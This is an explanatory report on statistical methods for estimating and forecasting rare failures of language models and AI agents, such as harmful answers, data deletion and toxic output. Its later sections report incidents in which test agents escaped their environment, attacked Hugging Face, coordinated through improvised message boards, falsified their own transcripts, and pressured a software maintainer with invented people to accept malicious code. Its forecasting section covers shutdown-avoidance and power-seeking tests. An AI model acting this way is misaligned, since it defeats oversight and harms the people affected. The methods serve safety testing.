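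Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated elicitation probability is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need an average of 10,000 answers to find one harmful answer.

In practice the weights vary. An answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so small differences at each word multiply into large ones over a long answer. Weakening the refusal direction further makes harmful answers more frequent, but it also moves the altered model further from the original and makes the weights more uneven. This is the reason for the third step.

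The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues also tested two models for flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison provides little evidence about elicitation probabilities below about one in 10,000. It left out requests for which ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, and when the probability is exactly one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains no harmful ones 37% of the time. Yet Angell and colleagues also report much lower estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. An estimate that low could mean that the model almost never gives a harmful answer, or that the altered model rarely produces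 the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

### The effect of harmless rewording

An accurate estimate of the elicitation probability for one request may poorly predict the probability for the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites kept the meaning and were not designed to defeat the models' safety training, but many changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

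Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes about twice in 10,000 tries. When the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimated rate rose to 45%, more than 2,000 times as high. This was the largest increase among 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite would have a smaller effect. Angell and colleagues sampled the original models' answers to the rewrites with the highest estimates and confirmed that harmful answers appeared quickly.

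A developer therefore has to sample the wording as well as the answer. Suppose 24 of 25 equally common wordings have an elicitation probability of 2 in 10,000, and the other has a probability of 45%. The average is about 1.8%, and almost all of it comes from that one wording. If the original question is among the 24, a test that used only that question would underestimate the risk about 90-fold. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the risk from untested requests.

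### Splitting runs that are heading towards failure

Splitting methods change how many times testers continue each partial run, without changing the model. When a run appears to be heading towards failure, testers copy it several times and continue each copy separately. They drop some of the runs that seem less likely to fail to make room for the copies.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a version of this method from molecular simulation. In a hypothetical example, a tester starts 1,000 runs of the agent on the same task, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them all partway through. In ten of them, the agent has started listing the contents of a live database.

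| Group at the pause | Runs before | Total weight | Runs after | Weight of each run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a live database | 10 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.00002 |
| Everything else | 990 | 0.99 | 500 | 0.00198 |

The total weight of each group stays the same, so copying a run does not inflate the estimate. If 25 of the 500 database runs go on to delete data and no other run does, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002, or one deletion per 2,000 runs. Without splitting, the tester would expect half a deletion in 1,000 runs and could easily see none. But the 500 copies come from only ten original runs, so they provide less evidence than 500 independent runs would.

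Liu and colleagues pause the runs repeatedly and regroup them each time. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the runs. A poor grouping does make it less precise, and can make splitting worse than ordinary sampling. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt for which about 1.24 stories per 100,000 were toxic:

| How they grouped partial stories | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
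|---|---|
| By the model's internal activations at first, then by toxicity score | Up to 2.2 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.4 times |
| At random | 0.2 times |

The toxicity score was a poor guide early in a story because a story can begin innocently and turn toxic later. Even the best grouping gave only a modest gain. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 2 per 100,000 across repetitions, which is larger than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million.

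The evidence that splitting improves on ordinary sampling is mixed for harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 answers per run, the splitting estimates for a disinformation request had a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. The harmful answer rate was 2.6%, so ordinary sampling with as many answers would have had about the same standard deviation. For a request about illegal goods, with a harmful answer rate of 0.25%, splitting had less than half the standard deviation of ordinary sampling. Both comparisons rest on only five repetitions.

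Splitting also has an advantage when the definition of failure changes after a test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a test, which raised the true failure rate from about 4 to 29 per 100,000, and estimated the new rate from the stories they already had. The best splitting estimates were within about 2% of the new rate, while two methods that sample from an altered distribution, including the one by Angell and colleagues, were about 60% too low. Those two methods had concentrated on the old kind of failure and seldom produced stories that counted as failures only under the lower threshold.

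Splitting is harder in practice for an agent's task than for a story, because copying a half-finished task means copying the files, databases and open connections the agent has been working with as well as the text. This is feasible in a simulated environment that the tester can save and restore, but much harder when the agent relies on an outside service that keeps a record of its earlier requests.

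### Reaching much rarer events

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to make the event more frequent. The training rewards progress towards the event and penalises the copy for drifting too far from the original. They then sample from the copy and reweight the results.

The reward can be simpler than the definition of failure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding only the delete command. In some of the resulting runs, the agent will try to delete data without the necessary permissions, which is harmless and only wastes samples. A reward that misses some ways of failing is a bigger problem, because the copy may then rarely fail in those ways and the estimate will usually be too low.

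Estimates have been checked for events as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling is impractical at that rate because it would need about 100 billion runs for a relative standard error of 10%. The check was possible because the event was very simple, the appearance of a particular word in a short text. The model computes a probability for every possible next word at each step, so averaging the chosen word's probability over ordinary texts gives an accurate reference even if the word never appears.

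For events with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. However, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small, old model, one estimate in 20 was wrong by a factor of about 16 or more. Such estimates could be accurate enough to distinguish one failure per million from one per billion, but not to decide whether an agent narrowly meets its failure-rate limit.

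Making a word more frequent is also easier than making a harmful sequence of actions more frequent. The agent's strictest failure-rate limit is about a third of the rate of the rarest event in the test, and nobody has shown that the method works at such low rates for failures that depend on the meaning of a whole run.

| Method | Access to the model | Lowest rate checked | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
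| Kim and colleagues | Answers only, plus a template for the inputs | 17 per 100,000, against stored answers | Cannot learn from failures it never sees |
| Angell and colleagues | Internal activations and word probabilities | About 1 per 10,000, against brute force | Too low if the altered model seldom fails in the same way as the original |
| Liu and colleagues | Ability to continue partial answers; internal activations for the best results | About 1 per 100,000, against brute force | Correct on average, but single runs vary widely |
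| Yang and colleagues | Full weights, which the tester retrains | 1 per billion, against a calculation for single words | Too low if the reward neglects some routes to failure |

An outside tester who can only send requests to a commercial model can use the cross-entropy method. They can also use splitting if the provider lets them continue partial answers. The other two methods are mainly for developers and for testers of models with public weights.

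*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Dorman and colleagues, describes a different method, which repeatedly makes small changes to a text and favours those that bring it closer to the event. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with verified rates below about one in 100,000, it found none of them. If a text is several changes away from any failure, the search may have no signal to guide it. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

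### Checks to demand

A developer who uses any of these methods to report a very low failure rate should also show that the method works on a failure common enough for others to measure by ordinary sampling. This check is called brute-force validation. If the agent wrongly overwrites a file once in 10,000 tasks, a million ordinary tasks will produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10%. The method's estimate can then be compared with this one. Agreement doesn't prove that the method works for failures that occur once in a billion tasks, but disagreement is a good reason to reject it.

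The developer should also repeat the estimate with several different sampling distributions, such as two less safe models made in different ways. If one gives 1 per million and the other 10 per million, the higher figure is usually more credible, because these estimates usually go wrong by missing a group of failures. In tests by Liu and colleagues with equal numbers of answers, estimates from the method by Angell and colleagues were 31% and 44% too low for two kinds of harmful request, but more than twice the correct rate for a third. Two distributions can also give similar estimates because both miss the same failures.

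Effective sample size shows how many failures the estimate really depends on:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Fifty failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If one of them has a weight 100 times as large as the others, the effective sample size falls to about 2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on one run. A low effective sample size is a reliable warning of a poor estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence of a good estimate because, as Yang and colleagues point out, failures that the test never produced don't affect the calculation. In the look-alike database example, the effective sample size was 50 even when the estimate missed half of all deletions.

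Finally, the test should include a defensive mixture, and the developer should report the results of its ordinary part separately. This leaves fewer samples for the failure-prone region. When Kim and colleagues raised the ordinary share from 10% to 50%, their largest reduction in testing effort fell from 156-fold to 83-fold. But if none of the ordinary tests fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of failures that the search overlooked. If one does fail, the estimate will jump, and the developer may be tempted to discard the result as an outlier. In the invented example, that result would be the only evidence of the fault with the obscure backup format.

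## Forecasting the worst deployment failures from test scores

The sampling methods in the previous section work only if testing produces some failures. A test without any can still be informative if testers measure each input's elicitation probability, which is how likely the input is to cause a failure. Suppose an agent would delete data in one of every 100 attempts at one task and one of every 10 million at another. It probably won't delete data in a single attempt at either task, but the elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of 100,000.

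*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment. Replaying realistic inputs works less well. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare.

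### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues call each input a query. Suppose that n queries arrive in use, with elicitation probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn. They define three measures of risk:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest of the n elicitation probabilities |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a stated threshold, such as 50% |
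| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn) |

Aggregate risk is the chance of a bad day from the first section, except that each task now has its own failure probability.

The measures can differ widely for the same system. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.001% and no query exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. An operator worried about any deletion needs the aggregate risk. Worst-query risk is more useful to a developer who wants to know how well the most effective attack prompt will work, since an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it.

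### Fitting the line

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher probability.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as i / (m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: log(share) = a × score + b.
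4. To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n. This is −(log n + b) / a. Convert it back to a probability.

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Suppose the elicitation probabilities at those two points are 10^-6 and 10^-4. Two points are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Rarity of the query | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
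|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 10^-6, measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 10^-4, measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2%, forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7%, forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in rarity, so each step multiplies −log p by two-thirds. A line through the plain logarithms of the probabilities would reach 1% at 1 in 10,000 and 100% at 1 in 100,000, then exceed 100%. The double logarithm prevents this because every score converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

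The forecast worst-query risk for a deployment of 100,000 queries is therefore 1.7%. If the same line holds for all the riskier queries, the aggregate risk is about 12%, because many queries with smaller probabilities add to the total. Based on the same line, the behaviour frequency, or share of queries with an elicitation probability above 10%, would be about one in 2.6 million.

### Why a straight line?

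Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the highest values in large samples. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three types. One is the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, each fixed increase in the score divides the share of queries that score higher by about the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

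Jones and colleagues justify assuming the Gumbel case by analogy with language model training. Picking the highest-scoring of n queries is a kind of optimisation, and in training, the logarithm of a model's error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. The analogy makes a straight line plausible for the scores too, but it doesn't prove that any particular model's scores follow one.

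### Tests on Claude models

To test the forecasts, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the researchers removed any that contained the key word of the answer. They then measured the elicitation probabilities in four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

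The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries as well as extreme ones.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than 2,000-fold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even a large ratio usually meant a difference of less than two percentage points. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error from about 100-fold to about 20-fold.

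The line had smaller average errors than the log-normal fit on the other measures too. In this table, an error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

| Forecast | Average error, line | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
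| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The last two rows come from an experiment on ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these answers might not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations. When they combined answers across sets of ten questions, the line lost most of its advantage over the log-normal fit, which was slightly better by one measure of error.

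### What the forecasts count as harm

Most of the results on dangerous substances use proxies for harm that take little compute. One is the probability that the model replies with one fixed sentence containing the answer. Another is the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Both can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without repeated sampling, but they don't account for other ways of giving the same information.

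A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested outputs closer to real harm. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Checking for a key word is a crude measure of harm, since a model could mention the word while refusing to help.

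The test and deployment queries in these experiments came from the same source, so the results show how well the method handles more queries of the same kind. They don't cover adaptive attackers, whose queries are not random draws from a fixed source. The deployments were also at most about a thousand times as large as the tests.

Angell and colleagues ran a similar check with their own estimates of elicitation probability. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict how likely the worst of the rest was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but they required little extrapolation because the remaining requests were only about 2.3 times as numerous as those used to make the predictions. If the split was random, rewordings of the same request would also have appeared in both parts.

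### Forecasts that were too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tests the method on 85,601 English prompts from real users, all labeled toxic in WildChat, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score is based on the probability that a model will begin its reply with an offensive word. The paper tests eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

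For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical shortfall ranged from 5-fold to 246-fold and did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

This was a hard test because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, and the ten highest scores out of 44 are not very extreme. The direction of the error could change with more prompts. On a similar offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when based on 1,000 prompts, but too high when based on 5,000 or 25,000. For some other properties, such as reply length, the average forecast was too high at all three test sizes. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

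### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum explain these mixed results by splitting the forecast error into parts:

| Part of the error | Cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The highest test scores depend on which queries happened to be in the test | Varies, but usually too high on average |
| Curvature | The true scores bend away from a straight line | Too low if they bend upwards as queries get rarer, too high if they level off |
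| Missing kinds of input | A rare, risky kind of query appears in use but not in the test | Too low |

Noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. If the 1-in-1,000 query in the example above had an elicitation probability of 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%, a 50-fold change. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. The standard way of assigning shares to the ten scores also tends to make the line too steep, which raises the forecasts. Even with a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times as large as that one. This upward bias may help explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time.

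Curvature depends on the model and the score. Fitting the line to more scores usually reduces noise, but it can increase the error from curvature because the line then covers a longer stretch of the tail.

The most dangerous forecasting errors come from kinds of input that are missing from the test. Suppose one query in 20,000 involves an obscure backup format, and the agent deletes data in half of those cases. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries stays at 1.7%. The deployment will contain about five, so the true worst-query risk is almost certainly at least 50%, and the aggregate risk is above 90% instead of the forecast 12%. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the scores on ordinary queries give no information about the fault.

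### Training a model to be forecastable

If no forecaster can predict a model's worst failures from ordinary inputs, developers can try changing the model. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune it so that the straight-line forecast becomes accurate:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the test set and forecast the highest scores in the deployment.
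3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast, with a penalty for disturbing its normal behaviour.
4. Repeat with a new random split at every step, then measure the error on sets of inputs held out from training.

Training a model only to reduce forecast error could reward it for failing more often if that makes its failures more predictable. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure on held-out prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

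They tested the new method in two artificial settings. In a password game, a small Qwen3 model is instructed never to reveal a secret word, and users try to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training with the new method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast afterwards. In a simulated grid with rare layouts full of traps, the new method cut the squared error 14-fold. Ordinary training for better performance cut it 15-fold, but the new method did better once both had a correction to the forecast. With the new method, the errors themselves shrank roughly eightfold in the password game and fourfold in the grid.

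The risk score in the password game covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the game by sampling 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a larger model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first word, and the trained model leaked it in none.

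Their first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts improved the forecasts at every model size, but afterwards most of the models' sampled replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. A gentler form of training kept the replies normal in 79 of 80 checks, cut the squared error 3.2-fold, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the headline figures from the artificial settings, where the researchers deliberately made the original forecast fail. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. The training also requires scores on deployment-sized sets that include the rare kinds of input, and a developer who has never thought of the obscure backup format can't include it in training either. Training on the score also makes it weaker evidence of safety, because the model has learned to do well on it.

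### Back-testing a forecast

A forecast deserves weight when the test queries come from the same source as real use, the score tracks the harm that matters, and the method has already predicted results on held-out data over a similar range. Developers can check the last condition with queries they have already scored. With 100,000 logged queries, they could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the score, the number of points on the line and the acceptable error before looking at the results.
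2. Divide the queries into ten separate blocks of 10,000.
3. In each block, fit the line to 100 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 9,900.
4. Report how often the forecast was too low, and by how much.

The blocks have to be separate. If the developer repeatedly drew 1,000 test queries at random from the whole set, the worst query would be in the deployment part 99% of the time. Hundreds of apparent back-tests would then compare the forecast with almost the same number. Even ten separate blocks provide limited evidence. If none of the ten forecasts is too low, the method could still be too low about a quarter of the time.

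Random blocks also make the test and the deployment alike by design. To check for missing kinds of input, developers should fit the line to one month's queries and forecast a later month, or leave out a whole type of task and see whether the forecast still holds. When Schwarzer and Niekum took test prompts only from the mildest type of attack in the password game and forecast the other types, the squared error more than quadrupled. Plotting the scores also helps, because a few points far above the line can reveal a separate kind of failure that an average error would hide.

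A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release or investigate the riskiest queries, since a false alarm usually leads only to some extra testing. A low forecast is weaker evidence, because the forecast can also be low when the system is unsafe but the test left out a dangerous kind of input.

Forecasting a year of the AI agent's 365 million tasks from a test of 100,000 means extrapolating by a factor of 3,650, which is further than Jones and colleagues checked. Measuring the elicitation probabilities may be harder than fitting the line. Running each test task 100 times at ten cents a run would cost $1 million, and if the agent deletes data once in 10,000 runs of a task, those 100 runs would usually show no deletions, giving a measured probability of zero that can't be used to fit the line. Testers can save money by dropping tasks that are unlikely to be among the top ten, and *Estimating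 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using rare-event sampling to get more precise estimates for the forecast. But if the agent's risk were spread evenly, meeting its strictest limit would mean a probability of about 3 in 10 billion on every task, far too low to measure this way. The forecast is useful only if the risk is concentrated in a small share of tasks and the test includes some of them.

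## Finding unlisted failures before and after release

Sampling and forecasting measure failures that somebody has already defined, on inputs that somebody thought to include, but some of the worst failures of 2026 surprised the organisations running the systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

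### Four ways to search before release

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works through the design to find how it could come about. It doesn't need a running system, so engineers can begin before there is anything to test. In one widely used method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts take each command a system can give and ask four questions about it. For the AI agent's work on databases, the answers go well beyond wrongful deletion:

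| Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| What if the agent omits a command? | It starts a migration without making a backup |
| What if it gives a command it shouldn't? | It deletes the live database instead of the test copy |
| What if it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order? | It deletes the old database before anyone has checked the new one |
| What if it stops too soon or continues too long? | It keeps its write access after the task ends |

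The result depends on how well the analysts understand the system. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal service and used it to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company's network controls addressed risks that included unauthorised outbound traffic and forbidden destinations. An analyst who had also asked what one agent could leave in the shared service for another might have found the problem.

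An analysis can also go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, when agents in a hacking test used their open internet access to target real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had judged such access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

In red teaming, people try to make a system fail. They are good at finding failures that take several steps or some trickery, but their findings depend on their skill, time and knowledge of the system. Automated search tries far more inputs, using a score to decide what to try next. It mostly finds failures that score highly, so a search for delete commands could easily miss an agent that emails a password to a stranger.

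Simulation runs whole tasks in a copy of the real environment. It can expose failures that arise when several parts interact, if the copy contains those parts. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this.

Testers should try combinations of conditions that are each fairly common, even if nobody expects the combination. OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents. At least one of those conditions was common. METR cites an estimate by the hacking benchmark's developers that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Researchers also told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least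 May.

### Why a count of findings is not a rate

Suppose a red team spends two weeks on the agent and reports 40 kinds of failure. This count can't be converted into a failure rate because there is no corresponding amount of use to divide it by. A third week would probably have produced more, and some of the 40 may never happen in real use. If next year's team finds only ten, the agent may have improved or the team may have been less skilled.

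Two teams testing independently can give a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain unfound. If one team finds 40 kinds, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team found half of what the first did. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy failures.

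AISI's incident shows how much depends on the choice of unit. Its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The figures by model are:

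| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall run rate of 8% has a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%, but it averages over very different models. The interval also assumes independent runs, but AISI reports that one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Dividing 19 by 122 would be even more misleading, because most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

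These figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in normal use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and had given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, the runs prove that this kind of behaviour is possible, which is a good reason to add it to the list of failures to test for.

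### Estimating what remains unseen

Failures recorded in normal use can provide an estimate of how often new types will appear. Suppose the agent's operator has recorded 200 failures and sorted them into types, and that 30 of the types have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once / failures recorded = 30 / 200 = 15%.

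To see why, imagine shuffling the 200 failures and looking at the last one. It is new if its type appears nowhere else in the list, which is true of 30 of the 200. The next failure should be about as likely to be new as that last one.

The estimate is fairly rough. If another ten types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%.

It also helps predict how much a round of repairs can achieve. If engineers completely fixed every recorded type of failure without causing new faults, about 15% of failures would still occur. If the 200 failures came from a million tasks, about 30 failures per million tasks would remain.

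The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and that the mix of failure types stays the same. An update, a new group of customers or an attacker can change the mix. The records must also include repeats of the same type of failure. Many bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to find faults, reward only the first report of each fault. If a list has no repeats, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100%, regardless of the true value.

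The number of types seen only once also depends on how the operator defines a type. Ten wrong deletions could count as one type seen ten times, or as ten types seen once if each database product has its own type. The operator should define the types before counting.

The estimate does not account for severity. The unseen 15% might consist of odd date formats, or it might include a deletion that destroys a customer's business. Applying the formula only to severe failures seldom helps, because there are too few for a stable estimate. With four severe failures, two of which are of types seen only once, the estimate would be 50%. A fifth failure would lower it to 40% if it repeated the type already seen twice, or to 20% if it repeated one of the types seen once.

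### Releasing in stages and running in shadow

A staged release gives a new version a small share of the work first. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day, a faulty update deletes data once in 10,000 tasks, and the operator takes a day to notice and withdraw it. A full release would cause about 100 deletions, while a release to 1% of tasks would cause about one.

This protects customers much better from common faults than from rare ones. If a stage covers 1% of the agent's million daily tasks, a fault that occurs once in a million tasks would take 100 days on average to appear, and the 3 million tasks without a failure needed to support a limit of one per million would take 300 days. Each stage should end after a set number of tasks, and the operator should know what failure rate that number can rule out. If the first customers are all volunteers with small test projects, the stage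 also provides little evidence about live databases.

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real cases, but its decisions have no effect. This works very well for the attachment detector, because the company can run the old and new versions on a million attachments and have analysts examine the few hundred on which they disagree. This comparison will not reveal malicious files that both versions miss.

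Shadow running is harder for an agent, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If the shadow version chooses a different command from the live version, it needs a copy of the customer's system to run that command in. Without one, the operator can compare only the decisions made up to that point.

### Sampling the logs

After release, reviewers can read only a small part of what an agent does. Suppose they can check 2,000 of a day's million tasks for wrong actions of any kind. A program marks 10,000 tasks as risky, for example because they include a delete command, and the reviewers read 1,000 tasks from each group:

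| | Risky tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the group | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Tasks reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks each review stands for | 10 | 990 |
| Failures found | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 200 | 990 |

The estimated total is 1,190 failures a day, or about 0.12% of tasks. Dividing the 21 failures by the 2,000 reviews would give 1.05%, nearly nine times the estimated rate, because half the reviews came from the riskiest 1% of tasks.

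Most of the estimated total comes from a single failure among the other tasks. The 95% interval for that group is about 25 to 5,500 failures a day. If the reviewers had missed that one case, the estimate would have been 200 failures in total, and by the rule of three the other tasks could still have contained about 3,000.

Catching failures and estimating their total call for different samples. To catch failures, reviewers should read risky tasks, where they find 20 times as many per hour. To estimate the total precisely at these rates, they should take about 96% of the sample from the other tasks. A sensible compromise is to reserve a fixed number of reviews for random tasks and keep those reviewers on them even when the queue of risky tasks is long. Only random reviews can reveal a kind of failure that the program doesn't flag as risky.

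Neither sample is much use for a deletion that happens once in a million tasks, since reviewing 1,000 random tasks a day would turn up one about every three years. For failures that leave a clear trace, a program should search every log.

All of this assumes that the logs are complete and accurate. In the Hugging Face case, METR checked completeness by trying to trace 100 random messages from the agents' message board to the agents that wrote them. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

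The accuracy of the transcripts was a bigger worry, because agents had researched how to falsify their own records and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out successful tampering. An operator should therefore record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Near misses and drift

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but was stopped or happened to cause none. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. Suppose a permission check blocks 10 wrongful delete commands per million tasks. If it lets through one wrongful command in 1,000, the agent will wrongly delete data about once in 100 million tasks. To meet the limit of 3 per 10 billion tasks, the check could let through no more than about one wrongful command in 33,000.

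Testers could demonstrate that by planting 100,000 wrongful commands and confirming that the check blocks them all, which is far easier than running 10 billion tasks. But the test won't cover the most dangerous case if the agent hides a deletion inside a long script and the testers never plant one that way.

The count of near misses also needs a denominator and an explanation, because it can rise when the agent becomes more dangerous, when customers give it more work, or when the check improves. A count of zero may mean that nobody is recording blocked commands.

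Near misses are most useful when they show what stopped the harm. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. Less careful people could have let the harm happen, so AISI can't count on the same protection next time.

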